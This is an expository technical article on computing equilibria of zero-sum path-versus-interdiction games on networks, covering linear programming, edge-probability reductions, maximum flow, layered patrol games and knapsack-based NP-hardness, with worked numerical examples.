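# Computing Nash equilibria of path-versus-interdiction games when both players have exponentially many strategies

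## The game, its mixed strategies and its equilibrium

In a path-versus-interdiction game, one player chooses a route through a network from a start node to an end node, and the other, the interdictor, chooses a set of edges to block, inspect or attack within a budget. Neither player sees the other's choice beforehand. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's loss is the other's gain. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) studies an early version motivated by drug smuggling, in which an evader crosses a network while an interdictor sets up an inspection point on a single edge. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) considers the road checkpoints that the Mumbai police began to schedule after the 2008 attacks. *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) studies how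 to route supply vehicles through territory where an opponent can destroy roads and bridges, using a model developed with the U.S. Office of Naval Research.

A predictable player does badly in these games, so both players randomise. For a small game, a short calculation gives the best way to randomise. On a real road map with several checkpoints, this calculation is impractical because there are too many routes and sets of edges to list.

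### The network and the two payoff rules

The network is a directed graph whose nodes are places and whose edges are the roads, railways or waterways between them. In the model of Černý and colleagues, each edge e has a travel cost T(e), which the path player incurs for using the edge; a penalty P(e), which the path player also incurs if the interdictor has hit that edge; and an interdiction cost C(e), which comes out of the interdictor's budget B.

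A pure strategy is one definite choice. The path player chooses a path f from the start node to the end node. The interdictor chooses an interdiction set S, which is any set of edges whose interdiction costs add up to at most B. If every edge has interdiction cost 1, the interdictor can choose at most B edges.

Under the *additive payoff*, the path player's total cost is

u(f, S) = Σ_{e ∈ f} T(e) + Σ_{e ∈ f ∩ S} P(e).

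The first sum runs over every edge of the path, and the second only over the edges in both the path and the interdiction set. The path player tries to minimize u, and the interdictor tries to maximize it. Since every travel cost is positive, the path player never benefits from including a cycle.

Jain and colleagues use a harsher rule, the *capture payoff*. Their path player may start from any of several source nodes and head for any of several targets, and each target t has a worth W(t). The interdictor places k checkpoints, one to an edge. The path player receives

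u(f, S) = W(t) if S contains no edge of f, and 0 otherwise,

where t is the target at the end of f. The path player now maximises u and the interdictor minimises it. (To compare the two rules, read the capture payoff as a cost of −W(t).) Travel costs drop out, and a second checkpoint on the same path adds nothing to the first, whereas additive penalties pile up.

In *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*, Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025) make the path player lose the target's worth when caught, instead of receiving nothing. With a single target, the new payoff is twice the old one minus a constant, so the best strategies stay the same. With several targets of unequal worth, the amount subtracted depends on which target the path player chooses, so the best strategies can change.

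### Three parallel roads

Take two towns joined by three parallel roads, with travel costs 1, 2 and 3. The interdictor can hit one road, and a path player who uses that road pays a penalty of 4. The additive payoff gives this table of costs to the path player:

| | Interdict road 1 | Interdict road 2 | Interdict road 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take road 1** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Take road 2** | 2 | 6 | 2 |
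| **Take road 3** | 3 | 3 | 7 |

If the path player always takes road 1, which has the lowest cost, an interdictor who notices this will hit road 1, and the trip will cost 5. Always taking road 2 would cost 6, and always taking road 3 would cost 7, so 5 is the best that a predictable path player can guarantee. Similarly, if the interdictor always hits road 1, the path player can take road 2 at a cost of 2, and if the interdictor always hits one of the others, the path player can take road 1 at a cost of 1. In every cell of the table, at least one player would do better by choosing a different road.

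A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. Let the path player take the three roads with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃. If the interdictor hits road j, the expected cost is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 4xⱼ. Only the expected penalty, 4xⱼ, depends on j, so the interdictor should hit the road that the path player is most likely to take. If the path player takes each road with probability 1/3, the expected travel cost is 2 and the expected penalty is 4/3, so the total is 10/3 whichever road the interdictor hits.

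The path player uses the slow road, road 3, as often as the fast one. The most promising change is to move probability from road 3 equally to roads 1 and 2, but this adds 4 units of expected penalty for every 3 units of travel cost it saves, because the interdictor can then concentrate on a busier road. If the penalty were below 3, the shift would lower the path player's total expected cost, and the player would stop using road 3.

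The interdictor's probabilities y₁, y₂ and y₃ have to make up for the differences in travel cost. They should leave the path player with no bargain:

1 + 4y₁ = 2 + 4y₂ = 3 + 4y₃ = v.

Adding the three expressions gives 6 + 4 = 3v, since the probabilities sum to 1. So v = 10/3, and the interdictor hits the roads with probabilities 7/12, 4/12 and 1/12. Every road then costs the path player 10/3 on average.

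So the path player can keep the expected cost at or below 10/3, and the interdictor can keep it at or above 10/3. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*. The number 10/3 is the *value* of the game.

### The minimax theorem and the full-table linear program

The two guarantees meet in every finite zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved this in 1928, and the result is the *minimax theorem*. Write x(f) for the probability that the path player takes path f, and y(S) for the probability that the interdictor plays interdiction set S. The expected cost is

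u(x, y) = Σ_f Σ_S x(f) · y(S) · u(f, S),

and the theorem states that

min over x of max over y of u(x, y) = max over y of min over x of u(x, y) = v.

The expected cost is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed. An equilibrium is a *saddle point* of this function, a pair (x, y) where x minimises the cost against y and y maximises it against x. A network with finitely many edges has finitely many interdiction sets and finitely many *simple* paths (paths that visit no node twice), so the theorem applies and an equilibrium always exists.

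The theorem also means that equilibria are interchangeable, a property that *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) traces to von Neumann. If a game has several equilibria, the path player's strategy from one and the interdictor's strategy from another also form an equilibrium, so the players don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play.

To compute an equilibrium, one starts from *best responses*. A best response is a pure strategy that does best against a given mixed strategy of the opponent. Considering pure strategies is enough, because the payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its parts, and an average cannot beat its largest part. As von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, explains, this turns the inner maximum into a list of inequalities, one for each pure strategy of the opponent. The path player's problem becomes a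 linear program, that is, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

minimise v
subject to Σ_f x(f) · u(f, S) ≤ v for every interdiction set S,
Σ_f x(f) = 1, and x(f) ≥ 0 for every path f.

For the three roads the inequalities are 5x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ v, x₁ + 6x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ v and x₁ + 2x₂ + 7x₃ ≤ v, one for each column of the table. The interdictor maximises v subject to Σ_S y(S) · u(f, S) ≥ v for every path f, with probabilities y(S) that sum to 1. This second program is the *dual* of the first. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two have the same optimal value, which proves the minimax theorem. It also means that solving one program in effect solves the other.

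### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

An algorithm for a large game usually stops a little short of the exact equilibrium, so it needs a measure of how far off it is. For a pair of mixed strategies (x, y), the *equilibrium gap* is the interdictor's best-response payoff minus the path player's best-response cost:

gap(x, y) = max over S of u(x, S) − min over f of u(f, y).

Adding and subtracting the current expected cost u(x, y) splits the gap in two:

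gap(x, y) = [max over S of u(x, S) − u(x, y)] + [u(x, y) − min over f of u(f, y)].

The first bracket is what the interdictor could gain if only it switched strategy, and the second is what the path player could save if only it switched. Neither can be negative, so if their sum, the gap, is at most ε, each is at most ε and neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Černý and colleagues describe a pair with a gap below ε as a 2ε-approximate equilibrium, but it is also an ε-approximate equilibrium. Zhuang and colleagues use the same sum and call it the "duality gap".

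On the three roads, suppose that both players ignore road 3 and split evenly between roads 1 and 2. The expected cost is 3.5. The interdictor cannot raise it, since hitting road 1 or road 2 yields 3.5 and hitting road 3 yields only 1.5. The path player can lower it to 3 by switching entirely to road 1 or road 3. The gap is therefore 0.5, all of it from the path player's possible improvement. The two best-response costs, 3 and 3.5, also bound the value of the game, which is 10/3. Best responses to any pair of mixed strategies give such bounds, so an algorithm can report them before it has found the value. The double oracle algorithm, which adds strategies a few at a time, can use the gap to decide when to stop.

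### If the path player sees the blocked edges

Much of the literature on network interdiction concerns a different game, called a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Holzmann (2019), in *Network Interdiction under Uncertainty*, describes the standard form, where the interdictor attacks some edges and the path player then observes the damaged network and takes the shortest remaining path. *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026) keeps this order of moves, but the path player, who still sees the interdictions, must rely on learned estimates of the underlying travel costs.

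In the sequential game the interdictor gains nothing by randomizing, because the path player sees the outcome of the draw before setting out. On the three roads, the interdictor's best move is to hit road 1, which gives the interdictor a payoff of 2. In the simultaneous game the interdictor's expected payoff is 10/3, so hiding the draw raises it by 4/3.

Holzmann gives a similar example, with two interdictions on a five-edge network. Under the best fixed choice of interdictions, the cheapest route has a cost of 4.8. A randomised choice raises the expected cost of the cheapest route to about 5.43, even though the path player knows the probabilities.

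*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) distinguishes observing the interdictor's probabilities from observing its moves. Suppose that the interdictor commits to a published mixed strategy y but keeps each day's draw secret. The path player responds with the path of least cost against y, and that cost is min over f of u(f, y). The interdictor therefore chooses y to maximize this minimum. By the minimax theorem, max over y of min over f of u(f, y) equals the value v of the simultaneous game, so committing first neither helps nor hurts the interdictor. In the three-road example, a path player who knows the probabilities 7/12, 4/12 and 1/12 still faces a cost of 10/3 on every road.

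This equality depends on the game being zero-sum. In one of Conitzer's examples, where the players' interests only partly conflict, the first player gets 1 in simultaneous play, 2 by committing to a single move and up to 2.5 by committing to a mixture. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves that in the zero-sum case of an infrastructure-monitoring game, a defender who commits to a mixture gets exactly the equilibrium payoff, and one who commits to a single visible move gets no more than that, as in the example of the three roads.

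Attackers in Mumbai may watch the police checkpoints for months and learn how often each road has one. If the police play an equilibrium strategy, this knowledge doesn't help the attackers, as long as they cannot find out where today's checkpoints are.

### How large the table gets, and what "hard" means

The linear program for three roads has three probabilities and three inequalities, besides the requirement that the probabilities form a distribution. In general it has one variable for every path and one inequality for every interdiction set, and both numbers can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A chain of 50 junctions with two parallel roads at each step has only 100 edges but 2⁵⁰ paths, about 10¹⁵.

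Jain and colleagues count the strategies on a fully connected network with 20 nodes and 190 edges. There are about 2 billion ways to place 5 checkpoints and about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ paths across all possible pairs of start and end nodes. One fixed pair has about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ paths, so the payoff table still has more than 10²⁵ entries. Their simplified road map of southern Mumbai has about 250 nodes and 600 edges, and there are roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ ways to place 10 checkpoints on those edges.

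Computer scientists consider the growth in an algorithm's running time manageable if it is *polynomial*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For an input of size n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many to finish in practice.

Linear programming solves a zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its full payoff table. In a path-versus-interdiction game, the input is only the network with its costs and budget, and the payoff table can be exponentially larger. As Conitzer points out, nobody can write down an exponentially large linear program in polynomial time.

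A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Whether fast algorithms for such problems exist is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Most researchers who prove a problem NP-hard stop looking for an algorithm that is fast on every input, but they may still find one that is fast on the inputs they care about. Fortnow similarly notes that practical solvers could keep working well even if P and NP differ.

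A problem can have exponentially many strategies and still be solvable in polynomial time. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, finds the shortest of the exponentially many routes between two towns on a road map without listing them, because the length of a route is the sum of the lengths of its edges. Under the additive payoff, the path player's best response is also a shortest-path problem, yet Černý and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard when edges differ in interdiction cost. Under the capture payoff, Jain and colleagues show that even computing a best response is NP-hard for both players.

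## Additive payoffs: why edge probabilities can replace distributions over paths

Under the additive payoff, the expected cost depends only on the probability that each player uses each edge, so the players can ignore almost all of the payoff table. If all edges have the same interdiction cost, a linear program with about two variables per edge solves the game.

### From distributions to edge probabilities

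Let r(e) be the probability that the path player's route uses edge e, and h(e) the probability that the interdictor hits it. Both are sums over pure strategies:

r(e) = Σ x(f) over all paths f that contain e,
h(e) = Σ y(S) over all interdiction sets S that contain e.

These numbers are the players' *edge probabilities*, or marginals. The players draw their strategies independently, so the probability that the route uses e and the interdictor also hits e is r(e) · h(e). The path player therefore pays the travel cost T(e) with probability r(e) and the penalty P(e) with probability r(e) · h(e). Expected values add up even when the events behind them are correlated, so

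u(x, y) = Σ_e T(e) r(e) + Σ_e P(e) r(e) h(e).

The right-hand side contains no paths and no interdiction sets, only edges. Two mixed strategies with the same edge probabilities are therefore interchangeable.

Suppose that a trip has two stages, with an upper and a lower road at each. One path player tosses a single coin and takes either both upper roads or both lower roads. Another tosses a fresh coin at each stage. Both use every road with probability 1/2. If the interdictor hits the two upper roads and each penalty is 1, the single-coin player pays 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, while the two-coin player pays 2 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and nothing a quarter of the time. The average is 1 in both cases. (Under the capture payoff the two plans would differ, since the single-coin player gets through half the time and the two-coin player only a quarter of the time.)

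### The path player's probabilities form a flow

The path player cannot pick the numbers r(e) freely, because they have to come from actual routes. Every route leaves the start node once, and it leaves each node along the way as often as it enters. An average over routes has the same property:

(total r on edges out of the start node) − (total r on edges into it) = 1,
(total r on edges into v) = (total r on edges out of v) for every node v other than the start and the end,
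r(e) ≥ 0 for every edge e.

Numbers that satisfy these conditions form a *unit flow*, in which one unit enters at the start node and leaves at the end node. The conditions are linear, so the unit flows form a polyhedron, called the flow polytope when it is bounded.

Any unit flow can also be converted back into a mixed strategy by *flow decomposition*. The procedure follows edges with positive flow from the start node to the end node. It gives this path a probability equal to the smallest flow on any of its edges, then subtracts that amount from each of them. At least one edge drops to zero, and the remaining flow still balances at every node, so the procedure can repeat. It ends after at most as many rounds as the network has edges. On a road map with 600 edges, the path player never needs to mix more than 600 routes, however many exist.

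If the network contains cycles, some of the flow may circulate around them. In *Security Games in Network Flow Problems*, Dahan and Amin (2016) therefore write the flow on an edge as a sum over paths and loops. An optimal flow has no loops, since they only add travel cost.

Flow decomposition assumes that the path player may take any path. Černý and colleagues mention that a planner may want to forbid certain combinations of edges, such as turns too tight for a truck. Edge probabilities do not record which incoming edge leads to which outgoing edge, so a decomposition could produce a forbidden route.

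### The interdictor's probabilities and how to sample from them

Write each interdiction set as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every edge that the interdictor hits. The possible vectors h are the weighted averages of these lists, and together they make up the *convex hull* of the interdiction sets. Describing this hull can be difficult when edges differ in interdiction cost. When all the costs are equal, the interdictor can hit up to k edges, where k is the budget divided by the cost of one edge, rounded down. The hull is then simply

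0 ≤ h(e) ≤ 1 for every edge e, and Σ_e h(e) ≤ k.

Every mixed strategy satisfies these inequalities, since no set has more than k edges. To see that nothing else slips in, one needs a way to turn any h that satisfies them into a distribution over sets of at most k edges. A method called comb sampling does this:

1. Lay the edges end to end along a line, giving edge e a segment of length h(e). The total length is at most k.
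2. Draw a random number z between 0 and 1.
3. Hit the edges whose segments contain z, z + 1, z + 2 and so on up to z + k − 1.

No segment is longer than 1, so no edge is chosen twice, and each edge e is chosen with probability exactly h(e). For example, suppose k = 2 and four edges have probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their segments end at 0.9, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.0. The interdictor hits edges 1 and 2 if z is below 0.4, edges 1 and 3 if z is between 0.4 and 0.8, edges 1 and 4 if z is between 0.8 and 0.9, and edges 2 and 4 if z is above 0.9. These four sets have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so edge 1 is hit with probability 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9.

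If each edge costs 2 and the budget is 5, the interdictor can hit only two edges. Without rounding, k would be 2.5, which would admit edge probabilities that no mixture of two-edge sets can achieve.

### A game between two polytopes

The original game asked for two distributions over exponentially many objects. The new one asks for two points:

min over unit flows r of max over h in the hull of Σ_e T(e) r(e) + Σ_e P(e) r(e) h(e).

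The objective is still bilinear, so the minimax theorem still applies, and the value is the same as before.

This approach also works outside networks. *From Duels to Battlefields* (2016) describes it as a general method for games with too many strategies to list. The method maps mixed strategies to marginal probabilities, solves the bilinear game over those probabilities, and maps the solution back to mixed strategies. *Dueling Algorithms* (2011) proves that the linear program for such a game grows with the number of inequalities that describe the two polytopes, rather than with the number of pure strategies.

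Some polytopes need exponentially many inequalities. Gupta, Goemans and Jaillet (2016), in *Solving Combinatorial Games using Products, Projections and Lexicographically Optimal Bases*, quote an earlier remark that there are "no standard techniques for linear programs that have both dimensions exponential". For bilinear payoffs, they use the ellipsoid method, a linear programming algorithm that does not need the full list of inequalities. It needs only a routine that takes a point and either confirms that it lies in the polytope or finds an inequality that it violates. A polynomial-time routine exists whenever any linear function can be optimised over the polytope in polynomial time. Under the additive payoff, this optimisation is the same as computing a best response. So if both players' best responses can be computed in polynomial time, an equilibrium can be too.

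### The linear program for equal interdiction costs

With equal costs there is no need for the ellipsoid method. Fix the path player's flow r. Hitting edge e adds P(e) r(e) to the expected cost, so the interdictor's best response is to hit the k edges where this product is largest. As a linear program, the interdictor maximises Σ_e P(e) r(e) h(e) subject to 0 ≤ h(e) ≤ 1 and Σ_e h(e) ≤ k. The dual of this program is

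minimise kλ + Σ_e μ(e)
subject to λ + μ(e) ≥ P(e) r(e) for every edge e, with λ ≥ 0 and μ(e) ≥ 0.

One optimal choice sets λ to the k-th largest of the products P(e) r(e), and sets μ(e) to the amount by which P(e) r(e) exceeds λ, or to zero if it doesn't. The objective then equals the sum of the k largest products, which is the most the interdictor can inflict.

The path player's problem was a minimum over r of a maximum over h. Replacing the inner maximum by its dual leaves two minimisations, which merge into one:

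minimise Σ_e T(e) r(e) + kλ + Σ_e μ(e)
subject to λ + μ(e) ≥ P(e) r(e) for every edge e,
r a unit flow, λ ≥ 0, and μ(e) ≥ 0 for every edge e.

A network with m edges and n nodes needs 2m + 1 variables and m + n − 1 constraints, not counting non-negativity constraints. For a map with 250 nodes and 600 edges, about the size of the simplified Mumbai map, this is 1,201 variables and 849 constraints. On the three parallel roads from the previous section, the solution is r = 1/3 on each road, λ = 4/3 and μ = 0, which gives 2 + 4/3 = 10/3, the value found there.

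The same computation yields the interdictor's strategy, since h(e) is the dual variable of the constraint λ + μ(e) ≥ P(e) r(e), and solvers report dual variables along with the solution. Written out, the interdictor's program is

maximise d(start)
subject to d(v) ≤ d(w) + T(e) + P(e) h(e) for every edge e from v to w,
d(end) = 0, 0 ≤ h(e) ≤ 1, and Σ_e h(e) ≤ k.

At an optimum d(start) is the expected cost of the cheapest route, and the constraints are the usual ones for shortest distances.

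If every h(e) must be exactly 0 or 1, the result is essentially Holzmann's formulation of the sequential game, where the path player sees the blocked edges, and that game is NP-hard. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (2026) shows that shortest-path interdiction with visible moves stays NP-hard even if the interdictor lacks the budget to disconnect any node from any other. Secrecy therefore makes the interdictor's problem computationally easier, because it allows h(e) to be fractional. A value of 1/2 means that the interdictor blocks e half the time, which makes no sense if the path player can see which edges are blocked.

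The reduction depends on penalties adding up. Holzmann also studies an interdictor who may hit the same edge several times and draws the location of each hit independently. If every hit on an edge adds the same amount to its cost, only the expected number of hits matters, and the problem is again a linear program. If later hits add either more or less than earlier ones, the problem becomes NP-hard.

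### Twenty stages with two roads each

Suppose a network has 20 stages, each with two parallel edges, for a total of 40 edges. The interdictor hits 5 of them, every penalty is 1, and every edge has the same travel cost, so only the penalties matter. The path player has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths, and the interdictor can choose 5 edges out of 40 in 658,008 ways. The full payoff table has about 6.9 × 10¹¹ entries, but each player has only 40 edge probabilities, and the linear program has 81 variables.

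Symmetry lets us solve this example by hand. If the path player uses every edge with probability 1/2, any 5 interdicted edges produce an expected penalty of 5 × 1/2 = 5/2. If the interdictor hits every edge with probability 5/40 = 1/8, any route of 20 edges incurs an expected penalty of 20 × 1/8 = 5/2. The path player can guarantee an expected penalty of at most 5/2 and the interdictor can guarantee at least 5/2, so the equilibrium penalty is 5/2.

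These edge probabilities can be turned back into strategies that use few routes and few interdiction sets. Flow decomposition might begin with the route that takes the left-hand road at every stage. Every edge on it has flow 1/2, so the route gets probability 1/2, and the remaining flow follows the route that takes the right-hand road at every stage. For the interdictor, comb sampling lays out 40 segments of length 1/8 and picks every eighth edge. This produces 8 disjoint sets of 5 edges, each with probability 1/8. An equilibrium of the whole game therefore needs only 2 of the more than a million routes and 8 interdiction sets, which combine to give 16 of the 690 billion entries in the table.

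The path player could also toss a coin at each of the 20 stages, which spreads the probability evenly over all 1,048,576 routes. The expected penalty is the same as under the two-route plan. But if the interdictor hits five left-hand roads, the penalty is either 5 or 0 under the two-route plan and usually 2 or 3 under the coin-tossing plan. A planner who dislikes large losses may therefore prefer to toss coins.

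### One inspector and a maximum flow

Washburn and Wood (1995) found an early and especially simple case of this reduction. In their smuggling game, an inspector who checks edge e catches an evader using that edge with known probability D(e), which may vary by edge. The evader minimises the probability of detection and has no travel costs. Because there is only one inspection, penalties cannot accumulate, so the probability of detection is exactly the additive expression Σ_e D(e) r(e) h(e).

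In this game k = 1, and the linear program shrinks to minimising λ over unit flows r with D(e) r(e) ≤ λ on every edge. Machado and Sinotti (2004), in *Conflito em redes*, set out how this becomes a *maximum flow* problem, which asks how much can run from start to end when every edge has a limited capacity. Divide the flow by λ. The result, r(e)/λ, is a flow of total size 1/λ that sends at most 1/D(e) along edge e. Making λ as small as possible means making the total flow as large as possible, so

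value of the game = 1 / (maximum flow with capacity 1/D(e) on each edge).

Edges with a high risk of detection have low capacity, so the evader tends to avoid them. An edge with no risk has unlimited capacity. Scaling the maximum flow down to size 1 and decomposing it into routes gives the evader's strategy.

The inspector's strategy comes from the max-flow min-cut theorem. A *cut* is a set of edges that contains at least one edge of every route, and by the theorem the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any cut. The inspector inspects only edges of such a minimum cut, choosing each with probability proportional to its capacity 1/D(e). Edges where detection is more likely are therefore inspected less often, and the probability of inspection times the probability of detection is the same for every edge in the cut.

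Suppose that two parallel roads, with detection probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, lead to a single bridge where the detection probability is 1/10. The capacities are 2, 4 and 10. The two roads form the minimum cut, with capacity 6, so the value is 1/6. The evader takes the riskier road with probability 1/3 and the safer one with probability 2/3. The inspector uses the same probabilities, and so inspects the safer road twice as often because detection there is half as likely. Every route crosses the bridge, but always inspecting it would catch the evader with probability only 1/10. If the detection probability on the bridge rose to 1/5, its capacity would fall to 5, it would become the minimum cut, and the inspector would always inspect it.

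Algorithms for maximum flow work directly on the network and are faster than general linear programming. Washburn and Wood also extend their results to unknown origins and destinations and to several interdictors or evaders. Machado and Sinotti require the evader to use each origin and each destination with a fixed frequency, as a smuggling network might if production and consumption are spread over known places. They could not reduce this version to one standard maximum-flow problem, so they solve a series of them, tightening an upper bound on the flow each time, and report good performance on a network with about 58,000 routes. The fixed frequencies are easier to handle in the linear program, where they only set the total flow out of each origin and into each destination.

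### When both players move through the network

An interdictor using air strikes can plausibly hit any set of k edges, but a patrol car has to drive from one checkpoint to the next. *Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) studies games where both players choose paths.

They start from a map and copy it once for each time step. Each edge in this *layered graph* runs from a place at one time to a place the player can reach by the next, and waiting is an edge from a place to its own next copy. A path through the layers is a complete schedule of movements. The number of schedules grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the graph grows only linearly. Their map of Lower Manhattan has 87 nodes, so 20 time steps need at most 21 × 87 = 1,827 nodes.

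The patrol can intercept the path player without using the same edge, for instance by coming close enough. So the payoff assigns a number Q(e′, e) to every pair of edges, where e′ belongs to the patrol's path and e to the path player's. It might be −1 if the patrol on e′ can intercept someone on e, and 0 otherwise. The path player's payoff is the sum of Q(e′, e) over all such pairs, and the path player now maximises. If the patrol's flow is z and the path player's is r, the expected payoff is

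Σ_{e′} Σ_e Q(e′, e) z(e′) r(e),

which again depends only on the two flows.

For a fixed patrol flow z, each edge e has an expected payoff of Σ_{e′} Q(e′, e) z(e′), and the path player looks for the path with the largest total. Let g(v) be an upper bound on what the path player can still collect from node v onward. The patrol's linear program is

minimise g(start)
subject to g(v) ≥ g(w) + Σ_{e′} Q(e′, e) z(e′) for every path-player edge e from v to w,
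z a unit flow, and g = 0 on the last layer.

The numbers of variables and constraints grow linearly with the size of the two layered graphs, so computing an equilibrium takes polynomial time. Černý, Ling and colleagues prove this for every payoff of this pairwise form.

They also use a simpler way to play a flow, without decomposing it. At each node, a player picks the next edge with probability equal to that edge's flow divided by the total flow into the node. Because a layered graph has no cycles, this rule reproduces the flow exactly. The player needs to know only the current place and time, not the route so far. Under this payoff, at least one equilibrium requires no memory of the route, though others may involve it.

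Černý, Ling and colleagues nevertheless consider the pairwise payoff a poor match for most security problems. It suits speeding enforcement, where a driver can get several fines on one trip, but not drunk-driving checkpoints, where the first arrest ends the trip.

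## Additive payoffs with unequal interdiction costs: hardness from the knapsack problem

Many interdictors face different costs on different edges, since destroying a bridge usually takes more effort than blocking a country lane. The linear program for equal costs relied on a short description of the edge probabilities that the interdictor can achieve. With unequal costs there is in general no such description, and finding an equilibrium becomes NP-hard. The proof uses the *knapsack problem* of choosing the most valuable collection of items whose total weight stays within a limit.

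### One route and a knapsack

Černý and colleagues turn any knapsack problem into a path-versus-interdiction game. Suppose there are n items, item i has weight wᵢ and value pᵢ, and the weight limit is W.

1. Lay n edges end to end, so that the only route from the start node to the end node uses all of them.
2. Give edge i the interdiction cost wᵢ, the penalty pᵢ and the travel cost 1.
3. Set the interdictor's budget to W.

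The path player has only one route. If the interdictor hits the set S, the path player's cost is n + Σ_{i ∈ S} pᵢ. The interdictor maximises this by choosing the set with the largest total penalty among those whose total interdiction cost is at most W, which is a knapsack problem. The value of the game is therefore n plus the optimal knapsack value. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding equilibria would solve every knapsack problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

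This argument uses hardly any game theory. The path player has only one strategy, so the interdictor knows the route and has no reason to randomise. All of the difficulty lies in choosing the interdiction set. The path player's best response is still a shortest-path problem, with length T(e) + P(e) h(e) on each edge.

On a network with many routes, the interdictor's best response is a knapsack problem too. Against a path player with flow r, edge e is an item with weight C(e) and value P(e) r(e). Černý and colleagues also include the travel cost T(e) r(e) in the item's value. This looks like a slip, since the path player incurs the travel cost whether or not the interdictor hits the edge. Suppose a route has two edges, the first with travel cost 10 and penalty 1, the second with travel cost 1 and penalty 5, and the interdictor can hit only one. Under their formula the edges have values 11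 and 6, so the interdictor would choose the first, although hitting the second does five times the damage. Their integer program for the same best response handles travel costs correctly.

### A budget for every day or a budget on average

Suppose a single route has three edges with penalties 6, 5 and 5 and interdiction costs 3, 2 and 2, and the interdictor has a budget of 5. Any two edges fit within the budget, but all three cost 7. The best set contains the first edge and one of the others, for a total penalty of 11.

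The problem becomes easy if the interdictor can hit a fraction of an edge for the same fraction of its cost and penalty. The interdictor then chooses edges in decreasing order of penalty per unit of cost. Edges 2 and 3 come first, with a ratio of 2.5 each, and use 4 units of budget. The remaining unit covers a third of edge 1, which adds 2, so the total penalty is 12.

In a mixed strategy, interdicting a third of edge 1 means hitting it one day in three. The interdictor hits edges 2 and 3 every day, so it spends 4 on two of the days and 7 on the day it also hits edge 1. Its average spending is exactly 5, but it exceeds the budget one day in three. The fractional problem therefore limits average spending rather than the cost of each interdiction set. That may suit a police force that can shift overtime between weeks, but it does not suit a commander who has only five missiles today.

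If the budget limit applies only on average, the only change to the linear program from the previous section is that Σ_e C(e) h(e) ≤ B replaces Σ_e h(e) ≤ k. The interdictor can then hit each edge independently with probability h(e). The value of this relaxed game is at least that of the strict game, because the interdictor has more options, and exceeds it by at most the largest penalty in the network. This is because, against any given flow, the greedy solution contains at most one partly hit edge, and dropping that edge leaves a set within the budget.

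Using the wrong kind of budget can also distort the path player's strategy. Suppose three parallel roads have equal travel costs, penalties of 6 each, and interdiction costs of 3, 2 and 2, and the budget is again 5. Under the strict limit, the interdictor can hit any two roads, so the path player should take each road with probability 1/3, for an expected penalty of 4. Under the average limit, road 1 looks safer because it costs more to hit, so the path player takes the roads with probabilities 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, for an expected penalty of 30/7, about 4.29. If the path player uses these probabilities against a strictly limited interdictor, the expected penalty is still 30/7, because the interdictor can hit road 1 and one other road, and the path player takes one of those two with probability 5/7.

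### Optimisation and separation

With costs 3, 2 and 2, the edge probabilities (1/3, 1, 1) satisfy the average budget, but no mixture of affordable sets produces them. Every affordable set has at most two edges, so h(1) + h(2) + h(3) ≤ 2 for every mixed strategy, but these probabilities add up to 7/3. Finding such an inequality is much harder in a network with hundreds of edges.

Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver (1981), in *The Ellipsoid Method and Its Consequences in Combinatorial Optimization*, explain how much harder. They compare two tasks for a bounded convex set K, such as the convex hull of the interdiction sets:

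- *Optimisation*: given a vector c, find a point x in K that maximises c · x.
- *Separation*: given a point y, either confirm that y lies in K or find a linear inequality that holds throughout K and fails at y.

Their theorem states that a polynomial-time algorithm for either task yields one for the other. (In its general form it allows small errors and assumes that K contains a ball of known size.)

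The ellipsoid method uses a separation algorithm for K to maximise c · x over K. It starts with a large ball around K and tests whether the centre lies in K. If it doesn't, the separating inequality rules out half of the ball. If it does, the method discards the half where c · x is smaller. It then encloses what remains in a new ellipsoid of smaller volume and repeats. The volumes shrink exponentially, so the centres that fall inside K soon come close to the optimum.

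For the opposite direction, we shift K so that the origin lies in its interior, and let K* be the set of vectors u with u · x ≤ 1 for every x in K. A vector u belongs to K* exactly when the maximum of u · x over K is at most 1, so an optimisation algorithm for K is a separation algorithm for K*. The ellipsoid method turns this into an optimisation algorithm for K*. Maximising u · y over K* then finds the inequality u · x ≤ 1 that y violates most, if it violates any.

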